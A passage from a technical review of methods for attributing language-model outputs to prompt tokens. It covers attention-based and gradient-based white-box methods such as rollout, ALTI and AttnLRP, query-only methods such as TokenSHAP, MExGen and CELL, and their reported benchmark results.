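The argument over whether attention explains predictions began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word and carries a memory forward. Many of these networks had a single attention layer, which weighted the memory states before the final prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested such networks on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence implies another. They reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

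For the first test, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation with the same scale as Spearman's. The average correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across the datasets. Leave-one-out scores and gradients usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Attention agreed better with gradients in a simpler network that processed each word separately, where the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network's memory caused the weaker agreement, because each state could reflect any word in the text.

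The second test changed a trained network's attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The exceptions included hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes. A few telling words probably decided those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

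Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and the network reduces each review to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

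Wiegreffe and Pinter trained rival networks that matched the original network's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one rival's attention clearly differed from the original's, yet its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. The differences in attention were much less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.

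Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of attention weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival network's weights. For diabetes, the scores were 0.753, 0.404 and 0.503, in the same order. The original weights evidently held information about which words mattered for the task, though the rival network's weights did just as well in a test on types of anaemia. On two news datasets, the original network's F1 score fell by less than 0.01 when they forced it to weight all positions equally. They concluded that attention could not explain much on those datasets, since the network did not need it.

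The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Trained attention weights are not arbitrary and can point to words useful for the task. But a network can make the same predictions with different weights, and the weights often don't match how much a prediction changes when a word is deleted. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. Transformers make the problem worse because every layer mixes information between positions again.

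### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to undo that mixing by following attention back through all the layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix $A^{(l)}$. It gives half of the total weight to the residual connection, represented by the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the layers together:

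$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of $R$ sums the strengths of all paths from one input token to one final position, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a two-layer model receives three tokens, "Tuesday", a full stop and "When?". It predicts the answer from the last position, so only that position's attention weights matter in layer 2.

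| Attention from | To "Tuesday" | To the full stop | To "When?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday", layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full stop, layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "When?", layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "When?", layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The layer 2 weights alone suggest that the model relied on the full stop. In layer 1, however, the full stop had taken most of its information from "Tuesday". Averaging each row with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

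$$(0.05,\ 0.4,\ 0.55)\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = (0.265,\ 0.295,\ 0.44)$$

The score of "Tuesday" rises from 0.1 to 0.265. The new score depends heavily on assuming that the residual connection carries half of the information. Without a residual connection, the score would be 0.76.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the effect on the correct answer. In the final layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, rollout improved the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13.

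Abnar and Zuidema also warned that in models that generate text, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so early tokens receive more attention simply because more positions can attend to them. In the invented example, if 20 layers all had the weights of layer 1, "Tuesday" would score 0.98, and so would any other word in the first position. Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

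Rollout also ignores the value vectors and feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets its rollout scores as a description of the attention pattern, without claiming that they track the model's internal vectors. Averaging across heads is another weakness because it treats every head as equally informative. AT2, a later method for long contexts, uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each head.

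### ALTI and information flow routes

The output of an attention layer is a sum of vectors, so a researcher can examine the vectors themselves instead of the weights. For each source token, the vector combines the attention weight with the value it multiplies, and the token's own residual connection is one more term in the sum. Earlier work had scored each vector by its length. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, scored it by how close it lies to the total. Their method is called ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. If the total $y$ is the sum of $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the share of $z_j$ is

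$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_k\|_1)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, take $z_1 = (2, 1)$, $z_2 = (-3, 1)$ and $z_3 = (3, 0)$, which add up to $y = (2, 2)$. Their distances from $y$ are 1, 6 and 3, and $\|y\|_1$ is 4, so their shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Scoring by length would have ranked $z_2$ first, even though it mostly points the other way. The zero is debatable too, because without $z_2$ the total would be $(5, 1)$. ALTI cannot show that a token pushed against the result.

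ALTI then multiplies the layers' shares together, as rollout does with attention weights. It calculates the residual connection's share from its vector instead of assuming one half. Ferrando and colleagues compared methods by deleting the highest-scoring 5% to 50% of tokens and averaging the fall in the predicted label's probability. For the language model BERT on film reviews, the average fall was 0.31 with ALTI, 0.21 with the better version of Integrated Gradients and 0.09 with rollout. ALTI produced the largest fall in every combination of model and dataset they tested.

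ALTI stops at the final layer's vector, before the model turns it into a prediction, so its scores are the same for every possible output. In a language model, it would give the same explanation for "Tuesday" as for "Wednesday", so it cannot be used to answer the contrastive questions that Yin and Neubig asked.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, applied the same measure of closeness to individual heads and feed-forward networks. Their algorithm starts at the final vector of the position that makes the prediction, scores everything that fed into that vector, and keeps the connections above a threshold such as 0.04. It repeats this one step down at a time until it reaches the input, producing a graph of the paths that mattered most. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2's graph shows how information reached the prediction "Mary".

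Finding information flow routes takes one forward pass. The usual alternative, activation patching, replaces internal vectors with ones from a different prompt and measures the effect, which takes one run per replacement. On 50 sentences, an automated patching method took 8 minutes and information flow routes took 5 seconds. The routes largely contained the attention heads that patching had identified, along with others that seem to help with almost any text. However, patching measures the effect of changing a vector, while the routes measure how closely vectors line up.

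ALTI and information flow routes also treat the attention weights as given. If a question matters mainly because it directs attention to the right sentence, its words may get little credit for the answer. To credit them, a method has to trace influence through the weights as well as the values.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP does this by extending layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts with the model's raw score for the target and passes it backward, layer by layer, as a quantity called relevance. Its central rule is conservation, which means that every layer has the same total:

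$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)}$$

In a layer that only multiplies and adds, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ added to output $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose one input adds 6 to a neuron and another adds -2, for a total of 4. If the neuron has a relevance of 8, the inputs receive 12 and -4. Unlike ALTI, LRP can therefore identify tokens that counted against the output.

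Attention doesn't fit this rule, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the prompt. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes, early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward networks. One of them, CP-LRP, held the attention weights fixed and sent all the relevance through the values.

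*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance of each product of attention weights and values equally between the two. It then passes the weights' half back to the queries and keys, using a linear approximation of softmax, the step that makes the weights add up to 1. This allows the words of a question to receive credit for directing attention. In practice, total relevance is only approximately conserved, because constant terms in the network can absorb some of it.

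In their 2024 paper, Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. They compared it with methods including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They reported that AttnLRP was far more faithful than existing methods, including those that alter the input. They also found that gradients were too noisy in large transformers and that neither Integrated Gradients nor SmoothGrad fixed this. AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, however many tokens the prompt has.

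That amount of computation covers only one target. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to study prompts for writing code. It computed separate scores for every token of the response, then averaged them over the code. Each new kind of layer also needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by applying rules to the basic operations that the software records when the model runs, so the same rules can apply to different model designs.

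Splitting products equally makes the scores depend on where the programmer put the brackets, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the final multiplication gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of the other two, which receive 6 each. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the result zero.

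You et al. also compared AttnLRP with the older CP-LRP on BERT, using reviews. CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out, and holding the attention weights fixed helped most in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP did better on tests that remove or restore many tokens in order of their scores. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether a user cares about single deletions or the whole ranking.

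### Rankings in 2026

AttnLRP no longer leads on long text. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B, an open model. Its RISE test removes tokens from the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures how probable the original response remains. Lower numbers are better because they mean the method ranked the important tokens higher. The table shows results for four of the tasks.

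| Task | Perturbation | AttnLRP | Information flow routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving two items among distractors | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA, which combines facts from several passages | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Following a variable through ten assignments | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Information flow routes beat AttnLRP on all 13 tasks, and AttnLRP came last of the seven methods on four of them. Liang and colleagues were testing a competing method of their own, but had no obvious reason to favour one older method over another. It matters more that they were explaining whole responses, including the reasoning. For that purpose, DeltaTrace and another recent method, FlashTrace, usually did better than both older methods.

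The order reverses in a test with images. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, compared eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about pictures. On the MMStar benchmark, AttnLRP came second when they removed or restored only parts of the image and third when they included the text, beating information flow routes both times. A ranking from one model or kind of input may not hold for another.

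### HETA and second-order effects

AttnLRP, like gradient times input, relies on linear approximations. Pramanik and colleagues (2026), who introduced HETA, argue that such approximations miss the structure of text generation, in which tokens affect each other as well as the output. HETA measures sensitivity with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the inputs change.

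The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ shows what second derivatives can add. Both inputs are necessary for a nonzero output. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, both gradients are 1, so a linear approximation predicts that setting both inputs to zero will lower the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1. Including the Hessian, which captures the interaction between the inputs, corrects the predicted drop to exactly 1.

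Second derivatives do not solve every problem with gradients. For the levelled-off function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient and the second derivative are both zero, so neither assigns any credit to $x$. The full Hessian is also very large. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, it would contain about 17 trillion second derivatives, so a practical method must approximate them or compute only some.

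On MMStar, Yuan and colleagues ranked HETA last of eight methods when they altered only the image, and sixth or seventh when they also altered the text. These results come from a vision-language model, so they are weak evidence about how HETA performs on text alone.

### What internal access rules out

All of these methods need internal access, though they use it differently.

| Method | What it uses | Scores depend on which token is the target | Can show opposition |
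|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | No | No |
| ALTI | Attention weights, internal vectors and the model's parameters | No | No |
| Information flow routes | The same, plus feed-forward outputs | No | No |
| AttnLRP | Internal activations and a modified backward pass | Yes | Yes |

Lyu and colleagues' survey classes methods that analyse a model's internal structure or pass information backward through it as white-box, meaning that they require internal access. Outside users therefore cannot apply these methods to a model that a company serves only through an interface, even if the interface returns log-probabilities. The company could run AttnLRP itself and return the scores, but its customers could not check them.

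Running an open model on the same prompt is a poor substitute for access to the commercial model. The open model can rescore the commercial model's response and produce attributions for it, but these would explain why the open model assigns the response a high probability. The two models may have learned different facts and rely on different passages.

Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, its internal numbers can be hard to obtain. A prompt of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million attention weights per head in every layer. Fast software therefore computes them in small blocks and discards them, so a method that needs the attention weights has to recompute them or use a lot of memory to store them. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, replace part of their attention with a running memory, and Liang and colleagues had to derive separate rules for Qwen3.5-9B's memory updates. Methods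 that only alter the prompt and observe the response avoid both problems.

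## Explaining generated text through queries alone, since 2023

A user with text-only access can compare the answer to the original prompt with the answer to an altered one, but has no log-probabilities to subtract. Since 2023, researchers have adapted deletion, LIME and Shapley values to such pairs of answers, using scalarizers to turn the difference between two answers into a number.

### Scalarizers

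The simplest scalarizers count words. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes one that measures what share of the new answer's words did not appear in the original. Suppose a model first answers "The meeting is on Tuesday". If deleting a sentence from the prompt changes this to "The meeting is on Friday", only one of the five words is new, so the sentence scores 0.2. If deleting another sentence produces "It takes place Tuesday", three of the four words are new, so that sentence scores 0.75, although the answer means the same as before.

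Other scalarizers use a second language model to compare meanings. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them alongside log-probability.

| Scalarizer | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, given the altered prompt | Probability |
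| Embedding similarity | How close the two answers lie when a separate model represents each as one vector | Text |
| BERTScore | How well the tokens of one answer match those of the other in meaning | Text |
| BARTScore | How likely a separate model is to write the original answer when its input is the new one | Text |
| Entailment | Whether a separate model judges that one answer implies the other | Text |

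The choice of scalarizer, the function that converts a model's output into a number, affects which parts of the prompt look important. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared BERTScore with a scalarizer from the SHAP software library that resembles BARTScore. The two scalarizers' rankings of the input had an average correlation of 0.75 for news summaries and 0.83 for questions about short passages. Rankings based on log-probability clearly differed from all the others.

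Monteiro Paes and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked parts and measured the effect with three scalarizers. Under each scalarizer, the ranking produced with that same scalarizer usually did best, so a method can look good partly because its developers tested it with the measure they used to build it. Log-probability rankings did well on all three measures, and the researchers recommend using them when probabilities are available. On the news summaries, BERTScore rankings came closest to them.

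Text-only scores also contain random noise. Most services pick each token partly at random, so a model can give two different answers to the same prompt, and a method that compares answers may attribute the difference to the deleted text. Dong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. If a service does not allow this, the user can rerun the unaltered prompt several times. If those answers have an average similarity of 0.9 to the first one, a similarity of 0.9 after a deletion is not evidence that the deleted text affected the answer.

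Rescoring a fixed response avoids this problem because the model chooses no tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that the log-probabilities can still shift slightly between identical runs, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time.

### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, estimate Shapley values from text alone. Their method splits the prompt into tokens or longer strings and collects the model's answer to the full prompt. It then collects answers to every prompt with one token missing, and to a random sample of prompts with more tokens missing. To compare answers, it turns each into a list of word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily, and computes the cosine similarity of the lists. If $v(S)$ is the similarity for the prompt that keeps the tokens in $S$, the score of token $i$ is

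$$\phi_i = \text{mean of } v(S) \text{ with } i \text{ kept} \;-\; \text{mean of } v(S) \text{ with } i \text{ removed}$$

If the sample covered every subset, this difference would be the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but gives all subsets equal weight. With no random subsets, the method ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and removing them one at a time gives answers whose similarities to the original answer are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. Before a final rescaling, the tokens' scores are 0.75, -0.3 and -0.45. The third token gets the lowest score even though removing it changed nothing, so a negative score here does not mean the token opposed the answer.

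Only the random subsets could reveal repetition, but they require many model calls. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared the estimates with values computed from all subsets and found that the random subsets did not improve accuracy until they covered about 40% of the possible subsets. That would take roughly 400 model calls for a prompt of ten tokens and 420,000 for one of twenty.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether TokenSHAP gave them low scores. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 when they assigned scores at random. Random scores should produce almost no gap, so much of TokenSHAP's 0.033 may be noise or a side effect of the test's design. The test also assumes that the inserted words had little influence on the model, which is plausible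 but not certain.

TextGenSHAP, which Enouen and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes each model run faster instead of reducing the number of runs. Wei and colleagues explain that it uses speculative decoding, in which a process that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. They classify TextGenSHAP as unsuitable for models available only through a commercial interface.

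### PromptExp

PromptExp can score prompt tokens in two ways. One requires access to the model's internals and applies Integrated Gradients to the output tokens one at a time. For each output token, it discards the credit given to previously generated words and rescales the rest. In an example with the prompt "info about US basketball team", the generated word "referred" receives 0.14 of the credit for the next word. Discarding that share and rescaling raises the score of "info" from 0.16 to 0.19. PromptExp then averages the scores over five output tokens, either spaced evenly through the answer or those in which the model was most confident.

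The other method masks one prompt token at a time and reruns the model. The analyst can compare the answers by log-probability, embedding similarity or the word overlap described above.

Dong and colleagues tested both routes on prompts that asked a model to label a sentence as positive or negative. They counted how often the label flipped when they replaced the highest-scoring words with random ones, then did the same with the lowest-scoring words. A good method should produce many flips in the first test and few in the second.

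| Method | Access | Llama-2, top / bottom words | GPT-3.5, top / bottom words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, embedding similarity | Text | 0.68 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.08 |
| Masking, word overlap | Text | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.05 |
| Masking, log-probability | Probability | 0.60 / 0.37 | 0.63 / 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients, most confident tokens | Internal | 0.68 / 0.32 | |
| Integrated Gradients, evenly spaced tokens | Internal | 0.55 / 0.36 | |

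Embedding similarity did at least as well as the methods with more access. That is encouraging for users of closed models, but the log-probability version had two handicaps. The model wrote a new answer instead of rescoring the original, and PromptExp looked up each original token at the same position in the new answer. One extra word at the start of a long answer could therefore misalign everything after it.

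The other handicap affected GPT-3.5, which returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. When the original token was not among them, the paper's formula used a log-probability of zero, which means certainty, so removing a word could appear to make the original answer more likely when it had made it very unlikely. The results are therefore weak evidence against using log-probabilities in general.

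PromptExp scores a word, a sentence or a whole component, such as the instructions, by adding up the scores of its tokens. This is convenient but favours longer passages. A 200-token example in the prompt whose tokens each score 0.01 gets a total of 2, while a ten-token instruction whose tokens each score 0.1 gets 1. Adding also cannot recover an effect that no single token shows, such as the effect of a date that the prompt states twice.

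Ten software developers who tried the tool rated its explanations as reasonable in 84% of cases, but they gave lower ratings for long prompts. One said the results were hard to interpret when so many tokens had scores.

### MExGen

MExGen, the framework that Monteiro Paes and colleagues introduced, works in the opposite direction. It scores large units first and breaks up only those that seem to matter. The procedure has four steps:

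1. Split the prompt into paragraphs or sentences, leaving out parts that do not need an explanation, such as the question.
2. Remove units, run the model and use a scalarizer to measure each change.
3. Compute a score for each unit.
4. Split the highest-scoring units into phrases or words, keep the others whole, and repeat.

For step 3, the framework offers leave-one-out and modified versions of LIME and SHAP. In the experiments, C-LIME, the modified LIME, used ten samples per unit instead of LIME's usual thousands. It removed at most three units at a time, so the altered prompts stayed close to the original. It gives each number of deletions the same total weight instead of weighting samples by similarity.

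L-SHAP, a modified version of SHAP, assumes that a unit interacts mainly with its neighbours. To score a sentence, it uses only the two sentences on either side. It measures the effect of removing the sentence when none, one or two of those neighbours are also missing, and combines the results. The number of model calls therefore grows only in proportion to the number of units.

For a document of 20 sentences with 20 words each, scoring all 400 words directly would take 4,000 model calls at C-LIME's ten samples per unit. MExGen would first use 200 calls to score the sentences. If it then split the top three into words, the second round would have 77 units (60 words and 17 whole sentences) and take 770 calls.

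| Procedure | Units scored | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| All words at once | 400 | 4,000 |
| Sentences, then the words of the top three | 20, then 77 | 970 |
| Sentences, then the words of the top one | 20, then 39 | 590 |
| Sentences only | 20 | 200 |

Splitting three sentences saves 3,030 calls, or about 76%. But each of the remaining 970 calls sends most of the document again, so together they would send more than 350,000 words to explain one answer about a 400-word text.

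The saving depends on the first round finding the right sentences. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, so 200 samples that each delete up to three sentences would delete a given pair together at most about three times on average. If two sentences state the same fact, these samples give C-LIME little evidence that they matter, and MExGen may never split them. L-SHAP can detect the repetition if the sentences are close together, but not if they are at opposite ends of the document.

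Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which groups tokens into clusters. They gave PartitionSHAP as many model calls as whichever of C-LIME and L-SHAP used more. They then removed the parts of the input that each method scored highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the effect on the output. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable.

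| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSum news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

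C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP in every row of the results table, by wide margins on DistilBart and narrow ones elsewhere. Leave-one-out used about a tenth as many model calls as C-LIME and still beat PartitionSHAP in three rows. It lost to PartitionSHAP in both rows for Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that the researchers treated as returning only text.

C-LIME identified more influential text in XSum articles than standard LIME, as implemented in the Captum library. Both methods scored the same units of text, and LIME had at least as many model calls, so the comparison isolates the effect of C-LIME's changes to the algorithm. The models tested are small by current standards.

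A survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners produced a different ranking of scalarizers. When C-LIME explained the same summaries with two scalarizers, 54.5% of participants thought BERTScore better explained how the model had written them, and 35.2% chose log-probability. Participants could see only the highlighted text, so their answers measure how plausible the explanations seemed. Users of *CafGa* (2025), which lets them customise attributions, rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those of MExGen and PartitionSHAP, but these ratings have a similar limitation.

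### JoPA

*JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), short for joint prompt attribution, searches for a small combination of prompt words that jointly influences the whole response. None of the methods above searches directly for words that matter together. In the meeting example with two mentions of Tuesday, a successful search would return both.

A prompt of 40 words contains 9,880 sets of three, and testing them all would take 9,880 model runs. Chang and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic search that tests only some of the sets. The resulting combination does not show how much each word contributed, and neither does the smallest set of words that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky searched for in 2016.

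### CELL

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, search for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a way the user has chosen. The result is a contrastive explanation: the model gave this answer because, with these words changed, it would have given that one. If $x_0$ is the original prompt, CELL looks for an edited prompt $x$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

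Here $f$ counts the edits, $g$ is a scalarizer that measures the chosen kind of change, and $\delta$ is the minimum size of that change. The user can ask for an answer that contradicts the original, is less helpful, or is worded differently.

In an example from Wei and colleagues, the prompt is "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" and the model answers "Airline". CELL masks parts of the question and has a smaller language model fill the gaps. After ten calls to the model, out of a maximum of 50, CELL changes "way to" to "price to". The model then answers "$1,099", and the search stops because an entailment model classifies the result as a contradiction.

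The example shows that the answer depended on the word "way", but it also exposes two weaknesses. A price answers a different question from an airline and doesn't contradict it, so the scalarizer accepted a change that a person might not. Also, "the best price to get from New York to Los Angeles" is awkward English, even though the gaps are filled to avoid unnatural prompts.

A simpler version, m-CELL, tries replacing each word, keeps the most effective change and repeats this on the remaining words. In the worst case this takes $n(n+1)/2$ calls for $n$ words, which is 210 for a 20-word question and 80,200 for a 400-word document. CELL instead has a fixed limit on calls. It begins with several edits, some to the original prompt and some to versions it has already edited, then uses more of its calls on the edits with the best results.

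Luss and colleagues tested both versions on 500 short prompts about moral questions, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. CELL found a contradictory answer for 58% to 71% of prompts, depending on how many words it replaced at a time, and m-CELL for 54% to 59%. CELL's successful edits changed the equivalent of 19% to 32% of the prompt's words. When CELL searched for a less helpful answer instead, it succeeded for 89% to 95% of prompts.

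When Llama was asked to write its own minimal edit that would produce a contradictory answer, it succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. However, CELL could try many edits and check the model's response to each, whereas Llama had one attempt.

CELL's success rate tended to rise with temperature. Random variation could explain part of the increase, because a second answer to the unedited prompt might also contradict the first. Running each unedited prompt several times would show how often this happens. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because CELL may not have tried a suitable edit.

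### Averaging over possible words

Deleting a word leaves a prompt that may be ungrammatical, and the model's reaction to the bad grammar becomes part of the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling the gaps with words from BERT, but found no measurable benefit over leaving them empty. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* takes the idea of replacement to its limit. It considers every token in the vocabulary as a replacement, and weights each by how likely the model considers it, given the rest of the prompt. For the token at position $\mu$ in prompt $p$, with response $r$, the score is

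$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_{p'_\mu} \Pr(r \mid p')\,\Pr(p'_\mu \mid \text{all other prompt tokens})}$$

where $p'$ is the prompt with $p'_\mu$ in that position. Because a language model predicts each token only from the text before it, the method uses Bayes' rule to combine the probability of each replacement with the probability of the prompt text that follows.

Suppose only Monday, Tuesday and Friday could complete "The meeting is on", and that all three are equally likely. If the answer "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.82 with the original prompt and 0.01 with either replacement, the denominator is 0.28 and the score is about 1.07. If another sentence made "Tuesday" almost certain in that position, the denominator would be close to 0.82 and the score close to zero. The method avoids ungrammatical prompts, but it still gives low scores to repeated information.

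A negative score means that likely replacements would, on average, have made the response more probable. One such score helped the researchers diagnose a bad answer from a small Llama model. The prompt had the labels "Passage" and "Question", and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score. "Sentence" was a more likely label, and when the researchers used it instead of "Passage", the model's garbled reply about the date of a space launch became coherent.

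The paper reports scores for eight models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. For six of the models, it also compares the method with five others, including LIME and gradient times input, and finds that the method usually performed better or nearly as well. Seven prompts are too few to rank the methods.

The method also takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so scoring a 40-token prompt would require evaluating about 2 million altered texts. The researchers suggest that future work restrict the sum to the most likely replacements.

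### Energy-based surrogates

All the methods so far query the model again for every new prompt. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do most of the work in advance. They collect a model's responses to many prompts and train a small network to judge whether a prompt and a response belong together. The network's output is a number called the energy, which should be low for real pairs and high for false ones. For a real pair $(x, y)$ and a set of false pairs $(x', y')$, training minimises

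$$-\log \frac{e^{-E(x, y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x, y)/\tau} + \sum_{(x', y')} e^{-E(x', y')/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much differences in energy matter. Some false pairs contain responses by people or other models, which teach the network to recognise the target model's style. Others match part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, which teaches it how content in a prompt relates to content in an answer.

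The network needed the second kind of pair to distinguish a relevant prompt sentence from a misleading one on the same topic. In a test on GPT-4o-mini's responses, it was right 57.2% of the time after learning from style alone, which is close to chance, and 95.4% of the time after learning from both kinds of pairs.

A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that explain a given response sentence. Training rewards it when the selected sentences have low energy with the response sentence and the discarded ones have high energy, and penalises it for selecting too many. Once trained, it needs no further calls to the language model.

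The training used 20,000 calls. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that LIME would use as many after 20 prompts, because their version made 1,000 calls per prompt. This comparison favors the trained method. The prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so C-LIME, at ten calls per sentence, would make about 150 calls per prompt and take 134 prompts to reach 20,000. Leave-one-out, at about 16 calls per prompt, would take 1,250.

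Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections by having models write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others, and measured how well each run preserved the target sentence. The score is the first result minus the second, so higher is better. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B under three scalarizers.

| Method | Entailment | Sentence similarity | Log-probability |
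|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text-only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching similar words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own ratings | 0.066 | -0.099 | -0.147 |
| Random selection | -0.244 | -0.107 | -0.180 |

The surrogate beats word matching under entailment but loses badly under the other two scalarizers, including log-probability. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard because it depends less on exact wording. Word matching does not query the model, but in this task the model mostly restates the listed facts, so the fact that resembles a sentence is usually its source. A harder test would use answers that combine several facts or draw on information from the model's training.

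The surrogate may also miss an unusual dependence in a single prompt, because it learns which kinds of prompt sentence usually go with which kinds of response. Ablating that prompt could detect the dependence. Rezaee and colleagues describe their scores as observational, and the networks they trained were specific to one task.

### Access and cost

Methods that treat the model as a black box can still require more than a commercial service provides.

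| Method | Minimum access | Calls to explain one response, with $n$ units |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | Text | $n + 1$, plus random subsets |
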